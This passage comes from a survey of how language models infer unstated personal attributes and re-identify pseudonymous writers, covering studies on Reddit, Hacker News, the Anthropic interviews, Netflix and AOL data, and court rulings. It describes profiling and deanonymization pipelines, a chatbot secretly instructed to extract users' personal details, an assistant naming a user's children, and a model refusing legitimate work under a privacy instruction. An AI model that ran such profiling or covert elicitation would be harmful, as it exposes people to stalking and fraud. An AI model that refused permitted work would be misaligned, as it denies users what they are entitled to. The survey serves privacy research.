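These ε values apply to each token and add up over a text. The chemistry teacher's passage has 28 words, so even if every word is a single token, ε = 10 per token gives a total of 280. At that total, the formula for belief allows almost any suspicion to become certainty. The protection in the experiment came from the damage the rewriting did to the text, and the researchers could establish that protection only by attacking the rewritten texts.

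Private decoding adds the protection while a model chooses the words of its answer. In DP-Fusion, which Rushil Thareja and colleagues proposed in 2025, software marks the private parts of a document and runs the model twice, with and without those parts. It then mixes the two sets of predictions, keeping the result close to the predictions made without the private parts. If the probability that the next word is "trawlers" is 0.1% without the private text and 60% with it, the mixed probability could be at most about 0.27% under a strict limit of ε = 1 for that word.

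This can guarantee privacy for the marked text, though the privacy loss again grows as the answer gets longer. But it protects only what the software marks, and if the software relies on an entity-level PII filter, most of the teacher's passage will be left unprotected.

Another form of private decoding works without marking. The model predicts the next word separately from each of many private documents, and the software samples from a combination of these predictions, so no single document can determine the result. This method can produce artificial medical notes that resemble a hospital's real ones, but it cannot faithfully summarize one patient's notes, for the same reason that the school's assistant cannot privately describe one message.

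### Prompts and repeated facts

Suppose the teacher's passage appeared once on a forum, and a developer trained a model on the forum's posts with a small ε. The model would be very unlikely to repeat the passage, and its answers would be almost the same as if the teacher had never posted. But anyone can copy the passage from the forum into a prompt, and the guarantee for the training data does not apply to text in the prompt.

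To estimate the teacher's age, the model must have learned roughly how old people are when their children start secondary school. Millions of documents contain evidence of this, so removing any one of them would barely change what the model learns. Differentially private training is designed to preserve this kind of general knowledge.

In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) propose a test to distinguish facts a model has memorised from those it has inferred. If an attack on a model reveals a fact about someone, researchers train a second model without that person's record and repeat the attack. If the attack now fails, this is evidence that the first model had memorised the fact. If it still succeeds, the model may have inferred the fact from general patterns or from other documents. For example, one document might state that a student works with a certain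 professor, and another that the professor teaches at a certain university. A model can combine them to infer the student's university, although neither document states it.

Repetition weakens the protection further. If 200 news reports and posts mention that a local fisherman has become a chemistry teacher, each may have a guarantee of ε = 2, but the simple bound for all 200 together is ε = 400. The same applies to facts about famous people, which a model may know without searching.

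In practice, the noise may keep a model from learning some repeated facts anyway. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on invented facts, with 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60 appearances. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and its data was tiny compared with the web. VaultGemma, with an ε of 2, still answered 11% of the general knowledge questions correctly, so a model trained with noise can learn some widely repeated facts.

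A model that can search the web does not need to have learned these facts in training. It can find the school's staff page when someone asks, and adding noise during training does not change what is on that page.

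## How language models infer attributes that a text never states

Differentially private training leaves a model's general knowledge in place, and a model can apply that knowledge to any text in its prompt. Suppose one account on an international forum posts three remarks over a year:

> The delay was outwith my control.
>
> I got stuck behind a hook turn again.
>
> My youngest starts prep in January.

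A PII filter might mask only "January". But "outwith" is a Scottish word for "outside", and a hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, which drivers make mainly in Melbourne. In Victoria, Melbourne's state, children start prep, the first year of school, at about five. The writer therefore probably grew up in Scotland, lives in Melbourne and is between 30 and 45.

The hook turn example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the study that opened this line of research. GPT-4 inferred from that phrase that a commenter lived in Melbourne.

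### How clues add up

Bayes' rule, which the previous section applied to published statistics, also applies to clues in text. If people in a group are k times as likely as everyone else to write a clue, seeing that clue multiplies the odds that the writer belongs to the group by k.

Suppose one forum user in 200 lives in Melbourne, so the odds that a given user lives there are 1 to 199. If people in Melbourne are 500 times as likely as others to mention a hook turn, a user who mentions one has odds of 500 to 199, a probability of 72%. If people in Melbourne are also 20 times as likely to mention a child starting prep in January, a user who mentions both has a probability of 98%. That figure is a little too high, because people elsewhere who mention hook turns are probably Australians too, and their children also start school around January.

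Many weak clues can matter as much as a strong one. Ten independent remarks that each double the odds of some occupation together multiply those odds by 1,024. The reader also has to apply each clue to the right attribute. The word "outwith", common in Scotland, suggests where the writer grew up, but they may now live in another country.

To predict what people write next, a language model has to learn which words, places, ages and jobs go together, so it can infer unstated attributes without explicit calculation. Staab and colleagues tested this knowledge on census records of foreign-born New Yorkers. Given a few facts about a person, such as occupation and area, GPT-4 estimated place of birth, income and sex almost as well as programs trained on about 100,000 such records.

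### The Reddit experiment

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 520 profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They looked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They had no record of the true answers, so they inferred them by reading the comments and rated each inference from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could see which forum a comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments and their dates.

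The test used the 1,066 answers that the researchers had rated at least "quite certain". A guessed age counted as correct if it was within five years. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the answers, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), reached 86% on location, and did worst on education (68%) and income (63%). Larger models generally did better. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the smallest model scored 51% and the largest 66%.

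Memorisation does not seem to explain these results. When the researchers gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments, the models reproduced little except well-known jokes, quotations and links.

The two human labellers spent 112 hours on the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, making it about 240 times as fast, at four cents a profile instead of just over four dollars. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4 because the human hours included rating certainty and difficulty.

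### Why masking removed so little

Staab and colleagues then masked the comments with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure, which they set to mask even low-confidence matches. The tool replaced names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and words such as "husband" with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to about 55%.

The effect depended on how hard the attribute was for a person to infer. These figures cover location, age, occupation, place of birth and income, which the tool was supposed to mask:

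| Difficulty for a human reader | GPT-4 before masking | GPT-4 after masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85% | 44% |
| 2 | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 4 (often needs a web search) | 84% | 53% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69% | 62% |

Masking helped most when the comment nearly stated the attribute. It also helped at level 4, where the clue was often something like the name of a local event, which the tool could recognise. It helped less at level 3, where readers had to reason from context or dialect. One level 3 comment, for example, is in Singaporean English, with "la" and "leh" at the ends of sentences. The tool has no category for such words, and masking them all would mean rewriting the comment.

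GPT-4 may not have relied on subtle clues for every answer it recovered. It still got 44% of the easiest answers right, so the tool probably missed some plainly stated facts, and GPT-4 may have guessed others from what is common. The fall at level 5 is a single answer out of 13. Staab and colleagues concluded that anonymisers need to improve and suggested that language models could help.

### Whose answers count as correct?

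The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers, who could be wrong about the author. If a woman's comments led both the readers and GPT-4 to think she was a man, GPT-4's mistake would count as a success. To check the labels, Staab and colleagues had about a quarter of the data labelled twice, and the labels agreed on 222 of 246 answers. That shows the readers were consistent, but they could still have agreed on a wrong answer because they shared a stereotype.

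The 85% figure also leaves out attributes that the readers could not infer. Eight attributes for each of 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the test covered about a quarter of them. GPT-4's correct guesses amount to about 22% of the total, and nobody knows how it would have done on the untested ones. The researchers had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, including many about particular cities. The result therefore does not mean that GPT-4 could infer 85% of these attributes for a random Reddit user.

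Researchers can be certain of the correct answers if they invent the people who write the text. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 comments by 300 invented people. Language models played these people in simulated forum threads and were told to reflect their profiles strongly without stating the attributes. Human judges could barely tell the comments from real ones. Because no real person is involved, anyone can use the data, and most later experiments do.

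SynthPAI probably makes inference look easier than it is. Its comments exist partly to give clues. Yukhymenko and colleagues also kept a person's label only if it matched the invented profile, which removed cases where the comments pointed to the wrong answer, as real comments can when people joke or lie about their age.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, used SynthPAI to test AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four copies of a model with different instructions. One plans, one fetches posts, one infers attributes from ten posts at a time, and one resolves contradictions. They compared it with Staab's single prompt and with software that extracts named entities. With GPT-4 as the model, the results included:

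| Attribute | Entity extractor | Single prompt | AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21% | 69% | 81% |
| Location | 30% | 80% | 88% |
| Occupation | 41% | 74% | 95% |
| Income | 26% | 67% | 76% |

The entity extractor's low scores show how much of the evidence lies outside the spans that such software looks for. AutoProfiler's lead over the single prompt is less certain. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reran both on SynthPAI with the newer GPT-4o and got 88.7% for the single prompt and 88.3% for AutoProfiler. The scoring was lenient, since a guess at a place could count as correct if it was right but less specific. Still, an attacker may need only a good model and one prompt.

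Real accounts are harder to score. AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one that AutoProfiler had rated high-confidence. But they had no outside record, so they could judge only whether the posts supported the claims. For doctoral students on Twitter, Du and colleagues could check the claims against homepages and professional profiles. AutoProfiler with GPT-4 got 90% of the attributes right, even though Azure's software had masked names, places and organisations in the tweets. Students who tweet about their research may be easier to profile than most people.

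Khan and colleagues studied 208 Reddit users whose age and sex appeared in the tags beside their usernames. After they removed comments that stated these facts directly, the single prompt was right 92% of the time. AutoProfiler failed to finish for 64 of the users, mostly those with long histories, and scored 57%.

A program built to record which posts it used for each inference typically cited about 3% of a person's posts, or a dozen out of 400. From those posts alone, the model recovered the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 8% from the same number of random posts. Evidence accumulates over a long history, but a few revealing posts supply much of it.

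### Base rates and stereotypes

Some attributes are easy to guess without reading the text. In a group that is two-thirds male, someone who always answers "male" will be right two-thirds of the time. A fair test therefore compares the model with a guesser who knows only how common each answer is.

GPT-4 passes this test when it infers sex. Staab and colleagues gave it tweets by 1,900 people from a collection with equal numbers of men and women, and it identified the sex of 90% of them correctly. The best program in a 2018 contest had scored 82% on a different sample from the same source. Age in SynthPAI is also hard to guess from base rates. Always guessing the median age gives an average error of 11.3 years, according to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026). The paper's attack cut the error to 6.6 years without reading the comments, using only a small sample of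 the numbers that a language model had stored in its working memory while processing them.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports the most informative test on real conversations. It used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age and country. The researchers removed messages that stated a person's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then gave the rest to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The model got the gender right for about 76% of people, compared with 66% for always answering "male". On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.86 for country, compared with 0.26 for always naming the most common country. For age group it scored 0.51, hardly better than the 0.48 of a conventional program trained on features of the histories.

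The result for country is less surprising given that Portuguese is enough to identify most Brazilians and that place names may have remained in the messages. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities, but according to its methods section, the researchers used the entity detector only to measure what people disclosed.

Llama's errors followed a pattern. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and got the age group wrong for all 59 people aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it treated technical subjects as evidence that a user was male and fluent English as evidence that a user was American. This is the same calculation as in the Melbourne example. If most people who write about Linux are men, a question about Linux raises the odds of "male" for everyone who asks it, including women, so a rule that is right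 for most people can be consistently wrong about the same minority.

Newer models also make such mistakes, and can be confident about them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o did about as well as the one-third expected by chance, but reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the link was weak.

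When Lee asked for the boy's age without offering options, no model was right more than a third of the time. Tests that list possible answers can therefore overstate how well a model could infer an unknown author's attributes, a problem that *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) also raises. Lee chose the three texts because they defied stereotypes, and warns against treating the scores as general error rates.

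*InferPriv*, the test in which AI assistants wrote routine messages for users, deals with base rates more directly. The researchers ran each request with and without records in the assistant's memory that pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes. Another model played the recipient and guessed the attribute, and the researchers subtracted the correct guesses it made when the records were absent. One reply asked a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which suggests diabetes without naming it. When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never stated the attribute, yet the recipient inferred it in 25% of cases after the subtraction. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was 16%. A case counted as a leak if the recipient could identify the attribute within three guesses from any of five sample replies, so a single reply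 would leak less often.

### Chatbots that ask

A chatbot can ask for clues that a person's old posts don't contain. Staab and colleagues gave a chatbot a hidden instruction to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. It told invented stories about itself, then asked casual questions about things such as the traffic or a favourite beer. For ethical reasons, a second copy of GPT-4 played the users and was told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 60% of the time for location, 50% for age and 68% for sex. The location result is the most impressive, since random guessing would get sex right half the time.

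In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on 502 real people and told them the purpose afterwards. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chatbot or one built to collect personal details. More than 90% of those who talked to the collecting chatbots disclosed personal details, compared with 24% when a form asked for them in return for a more personal chat.

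The chatbots that asked for personal information bluntly, or helped first and then asked, collected the most. A friendlier version, which offered sympathy, other people's stories and assurances of confidentiality, collected less than those two but more than the ordinary chatbot. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary one and were no more likely to report giving it false details. The experiment counted only what people disclosed, not what a model could have inferred from their answers.

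Users are poor at recognizing when a model could make such inferences. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short SynthPAI texts and asked which of eight attributes a model could infer. The participants did only slightly better than chance. A model can also infer many attributes from a single conversation, correctly identifying up to 15 of 21 in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026).

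### What a human reader could do anyway

People could infer unstated attributes from text before language models existed, as Staab and colleagues accept, and people reading comments produced the reference answers in the Reddit experiment. There is some evidence that models are now better at this than people. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on more than 500 invented social media profiles with text and pictures, and report that the models were more accurate than human investigators. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on cost, because AI models created the profiles and other models graded the answers.

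Cost matters much more for searching a whole forum than for investigating one person, whose old posts a jealous ex-partner can read in an evening. At the prices in the Reddit experiment, profiling a million accounts would cost about $4.3 million with paid readers and $38,000 with GPT-4. A fraudster looking for recently widowed pensioners could more easily afford the lower sum, and prices have fallen since.

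### Attributes without a name

Knowing a person's attributes does not necessarily reveal who they are. Melbourne has about five million people. If a million of them are between 30 and 45, one in 200 of those grew up in Scotland, and one in 20 of that group has a child starting prep in January, about 250 people fit the three remarks.

Errors in the inferred attributes make it harder to find the writer. If a model has an 85% chance of being right about each of four attributes, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 52% of the time. A search for someone matching all four would then exclude the real writer almost half the time.

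A company that runs a chatbot often already has the user's name and payment details, so it doesn't need to search for the user's identity. Each correct inference adds to what the company knows about that person. Removing names from the messages doesn't prevent this if the company still knows which account they came from.

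## How models get from attributes to a name

About 250 people fit the three remarks by the Melbourne forum user, so naming the writer requires a second source, such as a professional profile or a local news story. Finding that source used to take hours of skilled work or a program written for one particular dataset. Language models that can search the web now do much of this work, and several experiments published in 2026 measured how often they find the right person.

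### From a list of facts to a candidate

Lermen and colleagues divide the process into four stages: extracting facts, searching for candidates, comparing them, and deciding whether to give a name. The chemistry teacher's message shows what happens at each stage.

First, a model reads what someone has written and lists the facts that could distinguish them from other people. For the teacher, these are the subject, the size of the town, its only secondary school, the twins and the years on trawlers. The list can also include inferences, such as the teacher's approximate age.

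The model then looks for people who might fit. It might find staff pages or newspaper stories on the web. If the attacker already has a collection of profiles, software can turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and pick out the profiles whose embeddings are closest to the target's. This takes little computation but is imprecise. In one test with 10,000 candidates, the right person ranked first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time.

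Next, a model compares the shortlisted people with the target in more detail. A chemistry teacher in a harbour town who went straight from university into teaching does not fit, even if the other facts match.

Finally, the model rates its confidence in the best match, and the attacker ignores any match below a chosen level. Raising that level produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct. The results therefore include both precision (the share of names given that are correct) and recall (the share of people who could be found that the model correctly names).

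Each stage resembles ordinary work, such as summarising text or ranking search results. Lermen and colleagues therefore doubt that AI companies can reliably detect and block these attacks.

### Hacker News and LinkedIn

In the Hacker News experiment described at the start, a model carried out the whole process on the open web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. It gave no name for nearly all the others.

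Results on Reddit depended on what people wrote about. Among 25 users of academic forums, the model named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs in a software engineering forum, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. After Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers, many of the engineers' posts contained only general talk about software jobs.

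A larger experiment worked in the opposite direction, like a stalker who knows someone's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account. The attack started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
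| Embeddings, then comparison by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method found the right account for about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. Most of the gain came from the comparison stage, because embeddings alone often ranked a similar person above the right one.

The older method is a weak baseline. Lermen and colleagues adapted the scoring program that Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed for film ratings, giving it 332 professional attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. The gap therefore measures how much language models improve automatic matching of free text, but not how they compare with a good investigator. The 45.1% may also be somewhat high. In a separate analysis of how the number of candidates affects the results, the same method reached 33% at 99% precision with all 89,000 candidates.

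In that analysis, recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to the results that drops about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in candidates. They extended it to estimate a recall of 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. Nobody has run the attack on that scale. A group of 100 million is more than a thousand times larger than any they tested, and most of those people would write less about their work than Hacker News users do.

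### Reddit accounts cut in two

Few people publicly link their accounts, so Lermen and colleagues also made test cases by splitting single Reddit accounts in two. The attack had to match the two halves as if they were separate accounts of the same person.

One version of the test separated each user's earlier and later comments by a year. The attack tried to match 5,000 earlier halves with 10,000 later ones. It reached 67% recall at 90% precision and 38% at 99%, while the older method's recall stayed below 1%. But everyone in the test had written at least 200 comments over three years or more, which gave the models a lot of material. The best results also came from ranking the proposed matches against one another, which an attacker can do only when attacking many accounts at once. Without that step, recall at 99% precision was 20%.

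The other version used 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in smaller ones. The models could use only these people's opinions about films. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. It was much higher for people who had written more. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

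Splitting one account in two creates a test with known answers, because both halves belong to the same person, but the halves are probably easier to match than two accounts that someone keeps separate. The writer of a single account was not trying to keep its halves apart, while someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness may deliberately avoid the hobbies and places they mention on the first.

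### When most people cannot be found

In all these tests, every target had a correct match to find. On a real forum, many people have no public page that mentions the same facts as their posts. An attack on one of them can only return no name or a wrong one.

Lermen and colleagues therefore derive a formula for precision that takes this into account. Let *f* be the share of targets who can be found. Among those, let *h* be the share whom the attack names correctly and *w* the share for whom it names someone else. Let *a* be the share of unfindable targets for whom it gives a name anyway. Then precision is:

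*fh* / (*fh* + *fw* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

Suppose an attacker targets 10,000 accounts, of which 1% can be found. The attack names half of the findable people correctly and 5% of them wrongly, and it gives a false name for 1% of the rest. Of the 100 findable people, it names 50 correctly and five wrongly. Of the other 9,900, it gives false names for 99:

50 / (50 + 5 + 99) ≈ 32%

Two out of three names would be wrong. If everyone could be found, the same attack's precision would be 50/55, or 91%. To reach 90% precision when only 1% can be found, it could falsely name at most about one in 18,000 of the people who can't be found.

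Lermen and colleagues argue that a careful attack should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about the people in their tests. Even if they are right, the attack's precision would be lower for ordinary users than in the tests, because precision also depends on how many people can be found.

They also extrapolate that their method could keep 90% precision with a recall of at least 9% when only one target in 10,000 has a match. To do so, it could wrongly name at most about one in a million people who have no match, but they measured this rate on only 5,000 people. If the true rate were one in 5,000, a test of that size would still produce no false names more than a third of the time, and precision would be about 4%.

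The formula is less reassuring when the attacker already knows which group the writer belongs to. A manager who reads an anonymous complaint from one of the school's 60 staff knows the writer can be found, so *f* is 1 and there are only 60 candidates. A wrong identification also does harm, since the manager may punish an innocent teacher.

### Film ratings and search logs again

The original attack on the Netflix ratings needed a purpose-built program, and the one on the AOL search logs needed patient reporters. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could do the same with plain instructions.

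In a test on Netflix data, models received between two and eight of one subscriber's ratings and had to find that subscriber's record among 1,000. About half of the ratings had been changed by one star, and the dates had been shifted by up to three weeks. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method.

The original method was right slightly more often, 60.2% of the time, when Ko and colleagues let it accept dates up to 21 days off instead of 14. This comparison is fairer because some of the dates were that far off. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right only 53.3% of the time with two ratings, and its results varied widely between groups. With eight ratings, both models and the original method were right at least 97% of the time.

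Part of GPT-5's lead may come from guessing. The original method gives no answer when the two best records score about equally, and the test did not penalise wrong answers. The test also used a group of 1,000, which is far smaller than the full dataset. The more important result is that GPT-5 worked without anyone designing a scoring method for it, so an attacker no longer needs to know how to design one.

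Ko and colleagues gave 40 AOL search histories to a Gemini model that could search the web, after removing histories in which people searched for their own names or pasted in their CVs. The model proposed identities, and the researchers accepted ten after checking them against public records. Some of these people had searched for matters connected with their own businesses, which were listed in public registers. Others had a combination of profession, town and leisure interests that fitted only one person.

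Ko and colleagues chose the most promising search histories, which were long and kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so ten out of 40 is not a success rate for search histories in general. No one asked the ten people whether the searches were theirs. Still, the result makes the AOL case stronger evidence against PII filters than Thelma Arnold's identification did, because her searches included her surname and town.

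### Identities as a by-product

A model may also link records to a person even when the user has not asked it to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink to measure this. Each case has two tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and only one person appears in both. The tables share some ordinary columns and a few rarer details.

The researchers kept the tables the same and changed the request. In one case, the user wants to know whether customers who write many product reviews also spend more. In a second version, the user asks whether any customer appears in both tables, and in a third, the user asks the model to find a particular customer's anonymous reviews. The table gives the share of cases in which each model linked the right person:

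| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The figures for harmless requests probably overstate how often this would happen in an office. Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that required both tables, so a model that compared them row by row was likely to notice the person who appeared in both. Real tables are also larger and contain people who resemble one another. But the test shows that an analyst with no interest in anyone's identity can receive an answer that reveals it, and a PII filter would find no name to mask in the anonymous table.

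An instruction to protect privacy reduced linking in the harmless tasks to between 0% and 7%, but also lowered task completion by five to ten percentage points. When users asked about a particular person, the drop in completion varied by model. Claude 4.5 almost never made the link, but its task completion fell from 99% to 45% because it also refused legitimate parts of the work. GPT-5 made the link just as rarely, and its completion fell by only five points.

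*Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a similar case involving an assistant in everyday use. Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in a car. Meta's AI assistant suggested that she ask who the child was. When she did, it named both of her daughters, and it later estimated their ages from relatives' birthday posts. Robins told the magazine Futurism that she had never published their names on that account. The names seem to have come from years of posts by relatives, including grandparents.

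The report relies on one user's account and screenshots, so it cannot show how often this happens. The assistant's task was also easier than in the attacks on pseudonymous accounts, because the page's owner was already identified. But a PII filter on Robins's own posts would not have helped, since the names were in other people's posts.

### The Anthropic interviews

Anthropic's 1,250 published interviews are the best real test so far, because the participants did not publish links to their own names and several teams have attacked the same transcripts. Their counts cannot be added together, since they may include many of the same people:

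| Source | Transcripts attacked | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 6 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 |
| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | All 1,250 | 53 |

The first of these attacks, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found publications that matched six of the 24 scientists' descriptions of their work. Some were theses, which have only one author, so the match identified the interviewee. Others had several authors, so the match only narrowed the candidates to that group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The AI interviewer's follow-up questions had made some of the matches easier by drawing out details that the scientists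 had not given at first.

Li matched six of 24 scientists, or 25%, but had selected those 24 from a group of 125 because they seemed to mention published work. Six is about 5% of the whole group. Lermen and colleagues' model gave 11 names, two of which the researchers rejected because the transcripts contradicted them. The remaining nine matches are about 7% of the group. Ko and colleagues also found six, but they don't know whether these were the same six as Li's, because neither paper discloses the names.

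*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 transcripts, including interviews with other professionals and creative workers. On the first pass, the model reported a high-confidence match for 124 transcripts. Sixty of these matches were to Anthropic's dataset, which the model had found online, rather than to people, and three were to businesses. When Wen and Li reran those 60 transcripts, the model named a person for 11.

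That left 72 transcripts with a named person. Wen and Li repeated the attack up to four times on each and accepted a name only if it came up in at least three runs. Forty-two passed. They found one more through a version of the attack in which they searched for published works without asking who the interviewee was. This brought the total to 43, or 3.4% of all the transcripts. Scientists had a higher match rate than the other groups, probably because their publications are easy to search. Only three of the matches were creative workers.

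Repeating the attack removes matches that depend on a lucky search, but a model can make the same mistake four times. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants to check against, and none of these teams reports that an interviewee confirmed a match. The true number could be lower than 43 if some matches are wrong, or higher if the attack missed people. Wen and Li then built AgentDoxx, a set of invented interviews based on real people, so they would know the right answers.

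The count of 53 in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, from the same research group, is looser because it includes transcripts that fit several possible people. These 53 are the most vulnerable transcripts in the collection. After masking with Presidio, between 26 and 40 of them remained identifiable, depending on the attacking model.

A match reveals what a participant said in the interview as well as the fact that they took part. According to Li, some scientists criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own skills, or described uses of AI that might break their employer's rules. When Li reported the attack, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".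 But the AI interviewer had told the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which some of them may have understood as a promise of anonymity.

### Chat logs and court rulings

Ordinary conversations with a chatbot seem harder to trace than interviews about research. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group and selected 30 that contained personal matters. They masked names, e-mail addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 to a model that could search the web. It named one person, whom the researchers confirmed as a member of the group. The clues were an approximate location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of career events.

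The model identified one person from 30 conversations, a rate of about 3%. But the conversations had at most 12 possible authors, so it identified at least one in 12 of them. They were researchers, whose careers leave more public traces than most. The sample is too small to tell whether the risk for other users is higher or lower.

The strongest negative result concerns court rulings. For *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) ran several language models on 7,673 rulings from 2019 by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use software to help mask names and other details before publication. The court checked the plausible guesses. Two small models trained on legal text identified the same single person, while larger models produced no credible names.

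None of the models could search the web, so the result does not show that the people in the rulings would stay anonymous under a current attack. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only the 50 most promising rulings, and it kept answering that the text did not contain the person's name. They suggest that OpenAI had trained it not to guess. GPT-4 did much better on Wikipedia biographies with the names removed, where at least one of its five guesses contained part of the right name 71% of the time. But those people were well known enough to have an encyclopaedia entry, and the model's training data probably included text about them.

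A smaller experiment shows how much identification depends on outside sources. The researchers identified the people in seven rulings by laboriously comparing the rulings with newspaper articles. No single article was enough, because each reported different details. Without the articles, no model named any of the seven people. When the researchers added a search tool and about 1,700 articles, many of them relevant to these cases, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for five people, including one full name. It failed on the other two, whose cases the researchers had found easiest.

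We can't tell how many other rulings are at risk from seven cases that people had already solved. The researchers had also done the hardest part of the search by collecting the right articles. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the risk was minimal for the vast majority of rulings, but they expected it to grow as models gained search tools, and urged courts to repeat such tests regularly before publishing. A defendant whose case never reached the newspapers may still be hard to name, but if separate articles reported a defendant's arrest, job and sentence, someone could now ask a model to piece them together.

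## Naming an author from writing style alone

In the attacks described so far, something in the text connected the writer with an outside source, such as a research topic, a home town or a taste in films. An anonymous peer review may contain no such facts. Peer reviewers are researchers who judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, usually without signing their names. One might write:

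> The experiments are, to my mind, rather thin. I would like to see the baseline tuned properly; as it stands, the comparison flatters the method.

A PII filter would find nothing to mask here, and the text contains few details that someone could enter into a search engine to find the author. But "to my mind", "rather" and the semicolon are habits that someone who has read a lot of this reviewer's writing might recognise.

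### From counting words to recognising a writer

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text from the text itself. The classic methods count function words, such as "the", "of" and "upon", which people use when writing on any subject and rarely choose deliberately. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such counts to attribute the disputed *Federalist* essays to James Madison.

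Burrows' Delta, a method from 2002, compares how often writers use many common words. For each word, software measures how far a writer's rate is from the average, in standard deviations. Suppose "of" makes up 3% of the words in a typical text, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. An unsigned review with 3.8% scores +2, writer A with 3.6% scores +1.5, and writer B with 2.6% scores −1. On this word, the review is 0.5 away from A and 3 away from B. One word is too little evidence to identify an author, so the software averages these distances over a hundred or more words.

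A language model can learn an author's writing habits without anyone listing them. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the other seven.

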